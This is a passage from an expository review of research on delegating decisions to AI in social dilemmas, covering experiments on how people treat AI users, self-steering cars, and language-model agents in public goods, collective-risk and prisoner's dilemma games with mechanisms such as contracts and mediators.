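Suppose one conditional cooperator adopts the restricted delegate. Other conditional cooperators see this and cooperate, which is worth 8 to the adopter, including the extra satisfaction. Selfish players see it and defect, leaving the adopter with 1. The adopter's expected payoff is higher than a certain 2 as long as more than one player in seven is a conditional cooperator. So when the share of conditional cooperators is between one seventh and one half, the restricted delegate can produce cooperation that wouldn't happen otherwise.

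But selfish players earn 7 whenever they meet one of these delegates. Ao and Wu assume that types of people who earn more become more common over time. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer until nobody wants the restricted delegate, and the population ends up more selfish than it began. Players can avoid this outcome if they are able to refuse to deal with anyone whose delegate is unrestricted. In one equilibrium, both types then adopt the restricted delegate and nobody exploits anybody. The model is not based on data, and real preferences may not follow earnings so closely.

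### Why delegation helped in some experiments

Delegation increased cooperation in De Melo and colleagues' experiments and may have helped groups facing a 90% risk of loss, but in the studies described here it mostly encouraged selfishness or dishonesty. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results. Only the kind of instruction has been tested directly, and that test measured honesty rather than contributions.

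Instructions are a plausible explanation for the difference because most delegates in the collective-risk games followed explicit rules. A principal who wanted to free ride had to choose a delegate that contributed nothing, or enter contributions of zero by hand. In the die-roll task, explicit rules reduced honesty the least, but they still reduced it, whereas contributions in the collective-risk games stayed about the same or rose.

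The incentives also differ, but they alone do not explain the results. Contributing can be in a player's own interest in a collective-risk game, while lying about a die roll always earns the player more. De Melo and colleagues found more cooperation when people delegated in social dilemmas where the selfish choice earned more, and Terrucha and Köbis found less in the stag hunt, where cooperating earns more if the other player does the same. If only incentives mattered, both results should have been the opposite.

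Commitment may matter more. Committing to a delegate's decisions can keep people from retaliating over the ten rounds of a collective-risk game. The die-roll task has nobody to retaliate against, so delegation there offers moral distance without this benefit. A game played only once also lacks the benefit, because it has no later rounds in which a delegate could keep its principal from changing course.

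Principals might also show more restraint when they can see the harm. Members of a failing group lose their own money and can see why, while the cost of a misreported die roll falls on a research budget that few participants are likely to think about. The effect of the word "cheating" on the dial suggests that people hold back when they have to acknowledge what they are asking for. But the recipient in a dictator game is hard to overlook, and the two experiments on that game had conflicting results.

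Earnings could encourage or discourage later delegation. With the payoffs used above, a principal whose delegate defects against a cooperative person earns 7, more than the 5 from mutual cooperation, and has a reason to delegate again. When two defecting delegates meet, each principal earns 2. Selfish delegation might therefore spread while it is rare and become less attractive once it is common, unless people playing for themselves have also stopped cooperating by then.

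## How AI use changes the behaviour of other people

People may cooperate less with someone who consults an AI system or lets it decide for them, even if the system does nothing selfish. Conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more, may expect less from that person once they learn of the AI use, and so give less themselves.

Suppose each player in the 20-token game gives 2 tokens plus 0.8 times the average they expect the other three to give. If they all expect 10, they all give 10. Then three of them learn that the fourth has an AI adviser and assume that player will give nothing. The average they expect falls to 6.7 tokens, so each of them gives 7.3. Even if the AI user still gives 10, the mistaken belief makes the group contribute 8 fewer tokens and earn 4.8 fewer coins. Players who see what everyone gave can correct that belief only if there is another round.

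### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested how people treat someone when an AI system makes that person's decision. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the ultimatum game, a trust game and a coordination game in which players gain by making the same choice. The other 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones and found it difficult.

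In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. That player still received the money, so treating ChatGPT badly hurt that player. In some pairs the computer decided at random whether ChatGPT would take over, and in others the player decided.

When the researchers disclosed ChatGPT's role, the other player made two choices in each game, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), reports these shares:

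| | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the partner | 73% | 62% |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 77% | 70% |
| Make the most common choice in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |

People also offered less in the ultimatum game and returned less money in the trust game. Pairs would earn 6% less on average if both players made the choices they had made for ChatGPT rather than those they had made for a person. The loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

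People were about as generous when their partner had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT as when the computer had imposed it at random, so they don't seem to have been punishing partners for delegating. But they did act as if they expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a person. Personalising ChatGPT made no difference. When it decided according to a player's answers to seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they leaned towards selfishness or altruism, other players still treated it worse than a person.

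Cooperation did not fall when players were uncertain whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. These players scored 0.71 on the researchers' index of all the choices that affect joint welfare, compared with 0.69 for players who knew they faced a person. They had reason to suspect AI, since players delegated 42% of decisions when they could hide it, compared with 38% when they had to disclose it. Allowing for a 42% chance of facing ChatGPT should have lowered players' cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas from 57% to about 54%, but the index shows no sign of this fall.

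Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers asked players to choose. Players who knew about ChatGPT's role chose separately for a person and for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Players who were uncertain made only one choice. Researchers could rule this out by telling each player about just one kind of partner.

### When others might be consulting AI

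In Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment, people made every decision themselves. Among players who couldn't use AI, knowing that others might use it lowered contributions by 22%, from 9.53 tokens to 7.39. It also lowered effort in the weakest-link game by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. The paper reports these falls as 29% and 21% because it divides by the lower number in each pair.

Both estimates are imprecise because each condition had about 80 people. The rough 95% interval is about zero to 4.4 tokens for the fall in contributions and about zero to 4.4 hours for the fall in effort.

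The researchers also asked players what they expected and what they thought was appropriate:

| | Tokens, nobody may use AI | Tokens, others might | Hours, nobody may use AI | Hours, others might |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | 9.53 | 7.39 | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| What they expected others to give | 7.79 | 7.28 | 11.38 | 9.41 |
| The least they considered appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 | 10.98 | 8.85 |
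| The least they thought others considered appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 | 10.05 | 9.03 |

In the weakest-link game, players' lower expectations of others can explain most of the fall in the hours they gave. Players expected 2 hours less from others and gave 2.2 hours less themselves. When Atella-Suri and Kube adjusted for players' beliefs, the remaining effect was 0.4 hours and no longer significant.

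Expectations explain much less in the public goods game. Players gave 2.1 tokens less but expected others to give only half a token less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Matching others token for token would account for only half a token of the drop. After the adjustment for beliefs, the effect was still about 2.5 tokens. The contribution that players thought others considered appropriate fell clearly, so they may have given less because they felt less obliged to, rather than because they expected to receive less.

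These answers are hard to interpret because players gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices. Their stated expectations were also about what most participants in the study had given, not what the possible AI users in their own group would give.

Social distance is another possible explanation. On an 11-point scale, players rated their closeness to group members at about 6.2 when nobody could use AI, and at 5 for members who might use it.

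Each player also stated what they would give for every average contribution the others might make. Most players were conditional cooperators, 80% when others might use AI and 73% when nobody could. But for each extra token in the others' average contribution, conditional cooperators gave only 0.80 tokens more when others might use AI, compared with 0.94 when nobody could. By these estimates, the possibility of AI use hardly changes a conditional cooperator's contribution if the others give about 5 tokens each, but lowers it by about 2 tokens if the others give all 20.

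### What the AI systems would have recommended

Players who expected AI users to be selfish may have been partly right. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two chatbots for advice 100 times per game. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times and full effort 11 times, while Gemini recommended full effort 95 times.

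This disagreement could explain why effort fell in the weakest-link game, where the researchers had expected it to rise. Full effort earns 32 coins if the other three players match it and nothing if one of them gives no time, while keeping the hours guarantees 20. Counting only these outcomes, full effort earns more on average only if the chance that all three others give full effort is above 62.5%. That chance is about 86% if all three follow Gemini, but at most 11% if just one of them follows ChatGPT. A player who doesn't know which system the others use therefore has good reason to give less than full effort.

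People who could use AI themselves contributed 7.06 tokens and gave 10.84 hours, about the same as people who couldn't but knew that others might. Having access therefore seems to have made little further difference, although people who had it may not have used it.

Unequal treatment may also have affected contributions, as it might with a ban on any tool. Players in the group with higher contributions learned that the ban applied to everyone, while those in the other group learned that it applied to them but might not apply to others. Some players in the second group may have resented this or felt less like part of a team. An experiment that restricted another tool, such as calculators, could show how much of the effect comes from AI.

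### Less favourable perceptions but no clear fall in cooperation

In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025), one player in a pair could consult a chatbot and both players knew it. The 484 participants each played either a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma once. The researchers found no significant change in cooperation in either game.

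The prisoner's dilemma result is less reassuring than it sounds. Among players whose partner had the chatbot, 34% cooperated. The paper compares them with control players in the same role, of whom 36% cooperated. But the two roles in this game are identical, so all control players can serve as the baseline, and 42% of them cooperated. That difference of 8 percentage points is the same size as the fall Dvorak and colleagues found. Because only 50 players faced an assisted partner, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 9.

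The trust game results went in the opposite direction. Investors trusted an assisted partner 56% of the time, compared with 46% in the control group. When the investor had the chatbot, 68% of partners shared the money, compared with 45% in the control group. These differences weren't significant either, and the second comparison involves only about 20 people on each side.

Some perceptions did change. In the prisoner's dilemma, players without the chatbot rated their partners as more competitive than players with it did (0.69 versus 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1). In the trust game, partners less often expected an investor with the chatbot to cooperate (53%, compared with 82% in the control group).

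The evidence that AI users seem less warm is weaker. Investors rated partners who had the chatbot at 0.47 for warmth, while those partners rated the investors at 0.65. But the gap was almost the same in the control group, where nobody had AI and the ratings were 0.50 and 0.68. The gap probably comes from the game, in which a partner can take everything from an investor but not the reverse.

### An AI member in a repeated game

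In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one computer program. The researchers described the program as human to some groups and as AI to others. Each round, players had 100 tokens and saw only the group's total contribution and their own earnings. The program contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average.

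The label made almost no difference to how much players contributed. They gave 0.4 tokens less on average when they thought the fourth member was AI, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Players gave more if the others had given more in the previous round, whichever label the program had. The label also had no significant effect on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma they played afterwards.

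The program's own strategy had no significant effect either. The analysis controls for what the others gave in the previous round, so it may count some of the program's influence as the group's. But average contributions were also similar under all three strategies, and one member's behaviour is hard to detect in the total for a group of four.

About 19% of participants doubted what the researchers had told them about their group. Leaving these people out did not change the conclusion.

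### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what players knew, how often they played and how small an effect they could detect:

| | What players knew | Rounds | People per condition | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues, disclosed | ChatGPT decides for the partner | One per game | About 480 | Fell |
| Dvorak and colleagues, undisclosed | ChatGPT might decide for the partner | One per game | About 480 | No fall |
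| Atella-Suri and Kube | Others in the group might consult AI | One per game | About 80 | Fell |
| Shen and colleagues | The partner has a chatbot | One | About 50 pairs | No significant change |
| Mutzner and colleagues | One member of the group is AI | Ten | About 120 | No difference above 5% of the tokens |

Shen and colleagues found no significant change, but their sample was small enough that they could easily have missed a fall as large as the others found. Sample size can't explain the result of Mutzner and colleagues, because the data from their repeated game rule out an effect even half as large as the one Atella-Suri and Kube found, which was a fall of 11% of a player's tokens.

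Feedback may explain that difference. Players in a single round can only guess what the others will do, while players in the third round have seen the total contributions from two rounds. Atella-Suri and Kube's results fit this explanation, because the shares of conditional cooperators and free riders hardly changed when players could respond to known contributions. But contributions in the repeated game seem to have been similar from the first round, before players had seen any totals, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

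People's reactions may also depend on whether the AI system is a group member itself or a tool that someone else uses. A person who consults a chatbot may look calculating to others, which would fit the competitiveness ratings in the prisoner's dilemma. However, Dvorak and colleagues found that people reacted the same way whether or not their partner had chosen to use ChatGPT.

The number of AI members could also affect how a group behaves, and one among three people may not be enough to change it. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Letting players punish one another narrowed the gap, but only punishment and rewards together closed it.

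The results about uncertainty are the hardest to reconcile. Uncertainty about AI reduced cooperation in Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment but not in Dvorak and colleagues', which was much larger and used pairs. Atella-Suri and Kube put players in groups of four, and the players had just read that they were under a ban that might not apply to others. To find out which difference matters, researchers could repeat Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment without the ban, or with pairs.

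### Cars that steer themselves

AI can also change how people treat one another by removing the problem that made them cooperate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), pairs of drivers had cars with automatic braking or automatic steering. Automatic steering suppressed reciprocity between the drivers. Shirado and colleagues think its effect differed from that of automatic braking because drivers with automatic braking still had to settle who would give way, whereas automatic steering settled this for them.

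A second experiment, reported in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of steering in more detail. In 120 pairs, people drove small robot cars or virtual cars towards each other along a single-lane road. Each driver could earn up to $1.50 per round, and earned less the longer they took. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, and a driver who crashed and didn't reach the goal within 30 seconds earned nothing. Each pair played ten rounds, so the drivers could take turns giving way.

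Some invented payoffs show what automatic steering does to this game of chicken. A clear run is worth 10. Giving way costs a driver 4, and an automatic swerve at the last moment costs 3. The payoffs to one driver are:

| | The other drives straight | The other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight, without automatic steering | 0 | 10 |
| Drives straight, with automatic steering | 7 | 10 |
| Gives way | 6 | 6 |

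Without automatic steering, a driver earns more by giving way if the other drives straight. Two drivers who take turns giving way average 8 each. With automatic steering, each driver earns more by driving straight whatever the other does, so both drive straight and earn 7 each. They would still earn more by taking turns, but neither has an immediate reason to be the first to give way.

The experiment's results fit this logic. Without automatic steering, about 16% of rounds ended in a crash, and pairs took turns in about the same share of rounds. With automatic steering, crashes were much rarer and nobody took turns. Some pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you", and they did so much less often when they had automatic steering.

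The researchers classed 19.4% of behaviour as purely self-interested without automatic steering and 66.6% with it. This probably exaggerates the change, because they gave drivers no credit for automatic swerves, even though these let the other car pass. A better guide is how often drivers voluntarily gave way before reaching the distance at which automatic steering would take over, which was 61.3% of the time without it and only 23.5% with it.

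Automatic steering still raised drivers' total earnings, because they gained more from avoiding crashes than they lost by taking turns less. The loss of reciprocity would matter more if it carried over to situations where no machine prevents a crash, such as squeezing past a cyclist on a narrow road.

Both drivers in the 2025 experiment always had the same equipment, so the experiment can't show how an unassisted driver responds to an assisted one. The payoffs above suggest that an unassisted driver would stop giving way. If the assisted car always swerves in time, staying on the road is safe and earns the unassisted driver 10 every round, while the assisted driver gets 7.

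### Working alongside an automated teammate

People can also put in less effort when they work with automation. Atella-Suri and Kube describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025), in which adding an automated co-worker could lower a team's performance even when the automated co-worker outperformed human workers. Teams more often failed to coordinate, and people trusted less and put in less effort.

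Replacing a person with a more productive machine can lower a team's output if the remaining people cut their own output enough. Suppose three people each produce 10 units, and a machine that produces 12 replaces one of them. If the other two each drop to 8.5, the team produces 29 units instead of 30. An employer who tested the machine on its own would expect 32.

### Paying to punish AI users

People sometimes go further than withholding cooperation. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, asked whether people would pay to reduce an AI user's earnings. In the first stage, workers counted small pictures in five grids and earned a bonus of 100 tokens, worth £1, if they got all five right. Some could look up an AI system's answer. In the second stage, 491 people in the United Kingdom each received 40 tokens, which they could spend to destroy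 workers' bonuses. Each token spent destroyed 5 tokens of a bonus and gained the spender nothing.

| Tasks on which the worker used AI | Bonus destroyed, use observed | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI, so not all of this punishment was a response to AI use. Participants varied widely around the averages, and half destroyed 20% or less of the bonus of a worker who had used AI on every task. Each participant judged all 13 kinds of worker, including the one without access, which probably drew attention to how much AI each worker had used.

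Participants were slightly more suspicious of workers who said they hadn't used AI than of workers they knew hadn't used it. Even so, a worker who used AI on all five tasks would have lost fewer than 12 tokens by denying it, compared with an average of 32 by admitting it. This incentive to lie could help explain why people in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment delegated more often when nobody would find out.

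Punishment can help a group when it deters free riding, as it did in Fehr and Gächter's public goods games. But here AI users had taken nothing from anyone, so the punishment was a pure loss. Punishing a worker who used AI on every task destroyed 36 tokens and cost the punisher about 7. If people punish AI use whether or not it harms others, they will discourage helpful uses along with harmful ones.

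Participants who regularly used language models increased their punishment less steeply as workers' AI use rose. The punishment may therefore weaken as more people use AI, but the experiment can't show whether using AI makes people more tolerant or tolerant people are more likely to use it.

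## Language-model delegates and the rules between them

A user can delegate to a language model with a brief instruction, such as to look after the user's interests, and leave the model to decide how. In a social dilemma, these models, like any loyal delegates, can leave everyone worse off even when each serves its user well.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant gets more done for its user by sending more requests, but if most of them do so, the service slows down for everyone. Making the assistants more loyal to their users wouldn't help, because they would send even more requests. Users can't fix the problem by approving each request either, because the assistants act too quickly and too often.

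### When users copy the highest earners

Willis and colleagues gave three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) the rules of a game and asked them to describe a strategy in words. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The same model then turned its description into a program that played the game. The strategies stayed fixed during play, like those of the delegates that people programmed in the collective-risk experiments, but here the model chose the rule. The researchers collected 9,216 strategies and ran them in groups of up to 256.

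Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. There were three games:

- In the public goods game, the pot doubled and all players shared it equally.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, everyone received a benefit worth twice a contribution if at least half of the players contributed.
- In the common resource game, players harvested a stock, such as a forest. It recovered if they all showed restraint, but one round of intensive harvesting by everyone destroyed it.

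The same instruction led to different strategies from different models. In the public goods game, the collective strategies from Claude and GPT cooperated in about two thirds of the situations the researchers tested, while Gemini's cooperated in 39%. But groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, whereas groups with mostly selfish GPT strategies earned close to the lowest possible total.

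The researchers then simulated 512 users who could switch to a different model or attitude. Users played in groups of 4 or 64, compared their earnings with those of a randomly chosen user, and were more likely to copy that user's choices if they had earned more. After about 2,000 repetitions, the results were as follows, with 0% as the lowest possible total earnings and 100% as the highest:

| | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: earnings | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: earnings |
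|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably did better because some of them consisted entirely of collective users, who earned a lot together and attracted imitators. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective by chance, but almost no groups of 64 will be. The temptation to free ride was also stronger in large groups. In the public goods game, each contributed token returned half a token to the contributor in a group of four, but only about 0.03 tokens in a group of 64.

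These simulated users cared only about earnings, knew what others earned and could switch at no cost. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as showing which way such pressures push, not as a forecast. The figures depended on how strongly earnings influenced copying, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor results.

### Language models in the collective-risk dilemma

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues reported what language models do when they choose each payment themselves. The researchers used the usual six-player rules (40 units per player, ten rounds and a target of 120) and varied the risk of loss from zero to 100%.

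A group's best response changes sharply at a risk of 50%. Below that, the group does best by paying nothing, and above it by paying exactly 120. A group that always made the better choice would earn 25.5 units per player on average across all the risk levels. Groups made up of six copies of one model did worse:

| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected earnings |
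|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Every model except Grok paid roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk but in none at 10%. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% risk, but caution can't explain why every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk.

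Some of these failures don't show up in success rates. Grok's groups always reached the target but then kept paying, which left their members with very little. Qwen usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups narrowly missed the target.

When the researchers asked separately whether paying a fair share or paying nothing would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk. Yet when they played, they paid almost the same amount at both risk levels.

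The original prompt did not tell the models what goal to pursue for the principal. Adding an instruction that only their own final cash payoff mattered, with the wording otherwise identical, cut pointless payments at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3 for Claude and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly distinguished low risk from high, paying 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

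A delegate that works well with copies of itself may also fail with others. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when a Qwen player replaced one Gemini player. A single missed payment of 2 units can be enough to make a group fall short. When falling short carries a 90% risk of losing all remaining units, that missed payment cuts what each of the other five players can expect to keep from 20 units to 2.

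Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if users copied higher earners. Within a group, a player who pays less than another can expect to keep more whether the group succeeds or fails, unless failure means certain loss. In a population of six agents, copying therefore favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if users had picked models at random. In a population of 30, from which groups of six were drawn at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

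This doesn't contradict Willis and colleagues' finding that larger groups did worse. Willis and colleagues increased the number of players who shared an outcome, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and drew them from larger pools of agents.

### How far simulated agents can stand in for people

Neither of these studies involved human principals, and language models are imperfect substitutes for them. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used nine models in place of people to repeat a large experiment in which players in a network played prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours. A version of Llama 4 matched the human results most closely, reproducing the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off.

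The individual players were less realistic. In one network, their cooperation rates were too alike, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 for people. They also responded differently to their neighbours' choices than people did. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that current open-source models are not reliable substitutes for human participants. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit in which most of the collective effects reported in simulated societies disappeared or reversed under proper controls.

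For research on delegation, the models don't always need to resemble people, because real delegates may be models of the same kind. Simulations can show what follows from a given mix of instructions, but evidence about which instructions principals would give, and whether they would change them after a loss, has to come from people. These details matter, as the effect of stating the goal showed.

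### Four ways to change a prisoner's dilemma

Another approach is to leave the delegates selfish and change the rules so that they gain by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such mechanisms in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

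Without a mechanism, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) linked lower cooperation to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In CoopEval, however, Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning on or off.

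In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Each mechanism gives a selfish player a different reason to cooperate.

In the repeated game, the same two players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, so they play five rounds on average. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect 10 points. A player who defects immediately gets 3 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 7. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%.

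With reputation, players get a new partner each round but can see that partner's record. If every later partner defects against a known defector, cooperating again earns 10 points and defecting earns 7. But if only half of the later partners check the record and the rest cooperate, a persistent defector can expect 11 points, more than a cooperator gets. Partners also need to distinguish a free rider from someone who defected to punish one, which may require information about that player's earlier partners too.

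A mediator is a third party to whom players can hand their move. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both hand over their moves, but defect for a player who does so alone. One player's points are then:

| Own choice | Other hands over | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the move | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

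Delegating a move to the mediator never earns a player less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player also delegates. The mediator removes the risk of cooperating with someone who defects.

A binding contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 2 points. A lone defector now keeps 1 point instead of 3, and a lone cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. If both cooperate, neither gives up any points.

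Models in CoopEval had to propose their own mediators and contracts, vote on them, and then decide whether to use the winner. In the scores below, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the scores after a simulation in which users gradually switched to models that earned more.

| Mechanism | Points per player in the prisoner's dilemma | Score across four games | Score after users switched |
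|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 1.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 1.41 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 1.36 | 0.23 | – |
| None | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The mediator scored lower than the contract at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate their moves to it. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but still chose at random to remain unpredictable. Once users abandoned such models, the two mechanisms scored equally well.

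Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms, although in theory it can support full cooperation. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more information about the past made their results worse, perhaps because they handled long histories badly.

Switching to higher earners raised cooperation in CoopEval's repeated games but lowered it in Willis and colleagues' repeated games with large groups. A likely reason is that CoopEval's games had two or three players, so a defector could expect the others to respond. In an anonymous group of 64, one player's defection barely changes the total that the others see.

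Cooperation can also depend on which model the agents use. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and gave advice to newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those based on GPT-4o.

None of the four mechanisms guarantees cooperation, because everyone defecting and rejecting any contract is still an equilibrium. Communication may help players settle on the better equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues point out that non-binding talk can't remove the dilemma from a game played once. But when people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 in *Playing Against the Machine*, a chat before the first round raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Repetition could already make cooperation worthwhile, and the chat may have helped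 people expect cooperation.

### Agents that copy people

Designers could also build delegates to influence how people behave. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulated 1,024 players in groups of five and replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents. Players who earned more had more offspring, which inherited how likely they were to cooperate.

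When the agents always cooperated, players were no more likely to cooperate. Suppose each of five players can contribute one unit to a pot that is tripled and split equally, so each contribution returns 0.6 units to its owner. If four agents contribute, the remaining player earns 2.4 units by giving nothing and 2 by contributing. If nobody else contributes, the player earns 0 by giving nothing and loses 0.4 by contributing. The agents' contributions raise the player's earnings, but the player still earns 0.4 units less by contributing than by giving nothing.

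When players controlled the agents, they made the agents cooperate but remained as selfish as before themselves. Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?* says this made the situation worse, but in the simulation the conditions under which players cooperated did not change. The players could be generous with the agents' contributions because those contributions didn't reduce their own payoffs. In practice, a delegate's contributions usually come from the principal's resources, so this result doesn't show that people would instruct their own delegates to be generous.

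Agents that copied the player did raise cooperation. If two of the four neighbours copy the player in the example, contributing brings in two further contributions. Together the three contributions return 1.8 units to the player, who has paid only one. In general, contributing pays if:

multiplier ≥ group size / (1 + share of copying neighbours × number of neighbours)

In a group of five with no copying agents, the multiplier must be at least 5. This minimum falls to about 1.67 if half of the player's four neighbours copy the player, and to 1 if all four do.

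Copying has an unusually strong effect in the simulation because the agents in each game copy only one player. Real groups may contain several people. If the two agents copied the average choice of three people, one person's contribution of one unit would raise the agents' combined contributions by only two thirds of a unit. That person would get back exactly the one unit contributed, rather than gaining 0.8 units. The simulation also assumes that agents observe people perfectly, and it does not model whether anyone would want to own an agent that spends money to reward other people's cooperation.

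*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds, knowing whether that partner was human. They cooperated with fair LLM agents about as often as with people, but less often with agents that always cooperated or acted selfishly.

Other models suggest that the effect of artificial agents depends on their number and on what people can observe. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, find that an intermediate share of agents promotes cooperation best, whereas in Hintze and Adami's model adding copying agents always helps. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* finds that even an agent with a fixed strategy can raise cooperation by helping people recognise when someone had a good reason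 to defect.

### Enforcement, opting out and harm to outsiders

Contracts achieved the highest scores in CoopEval, but they work only if someone enforces them. Suppose a cheated player collects the agreed 2 points only 40% of the time. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.2 points on average, more than the 2 from cooperating. Raising the payment to 3 would restore the incentive to cooperate, as long as the cheated player could still identify the defector and collect.

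A mediator must also follow its announced rule, and a reputation system needs accurate records. A government might need to require Hintze and Adami's copying agents. Repeated interaction needs no outside enforcer, since players can respond to defection themselves, but *Collective cooperative intelligence* notes that such reciprocity is hard to sustain among many anonymous participants. It also notes that no single outside actor has the power to enforce cooperation on global public goods such as the climate.

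Delegates could enforce the rules themselves, but this creates another dilemma. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, models choose whether to join an institution whose members can pay to enforce contributions. Everyone benefits from enforcement no matter who pays for it, so each model has a reason to let others pay.

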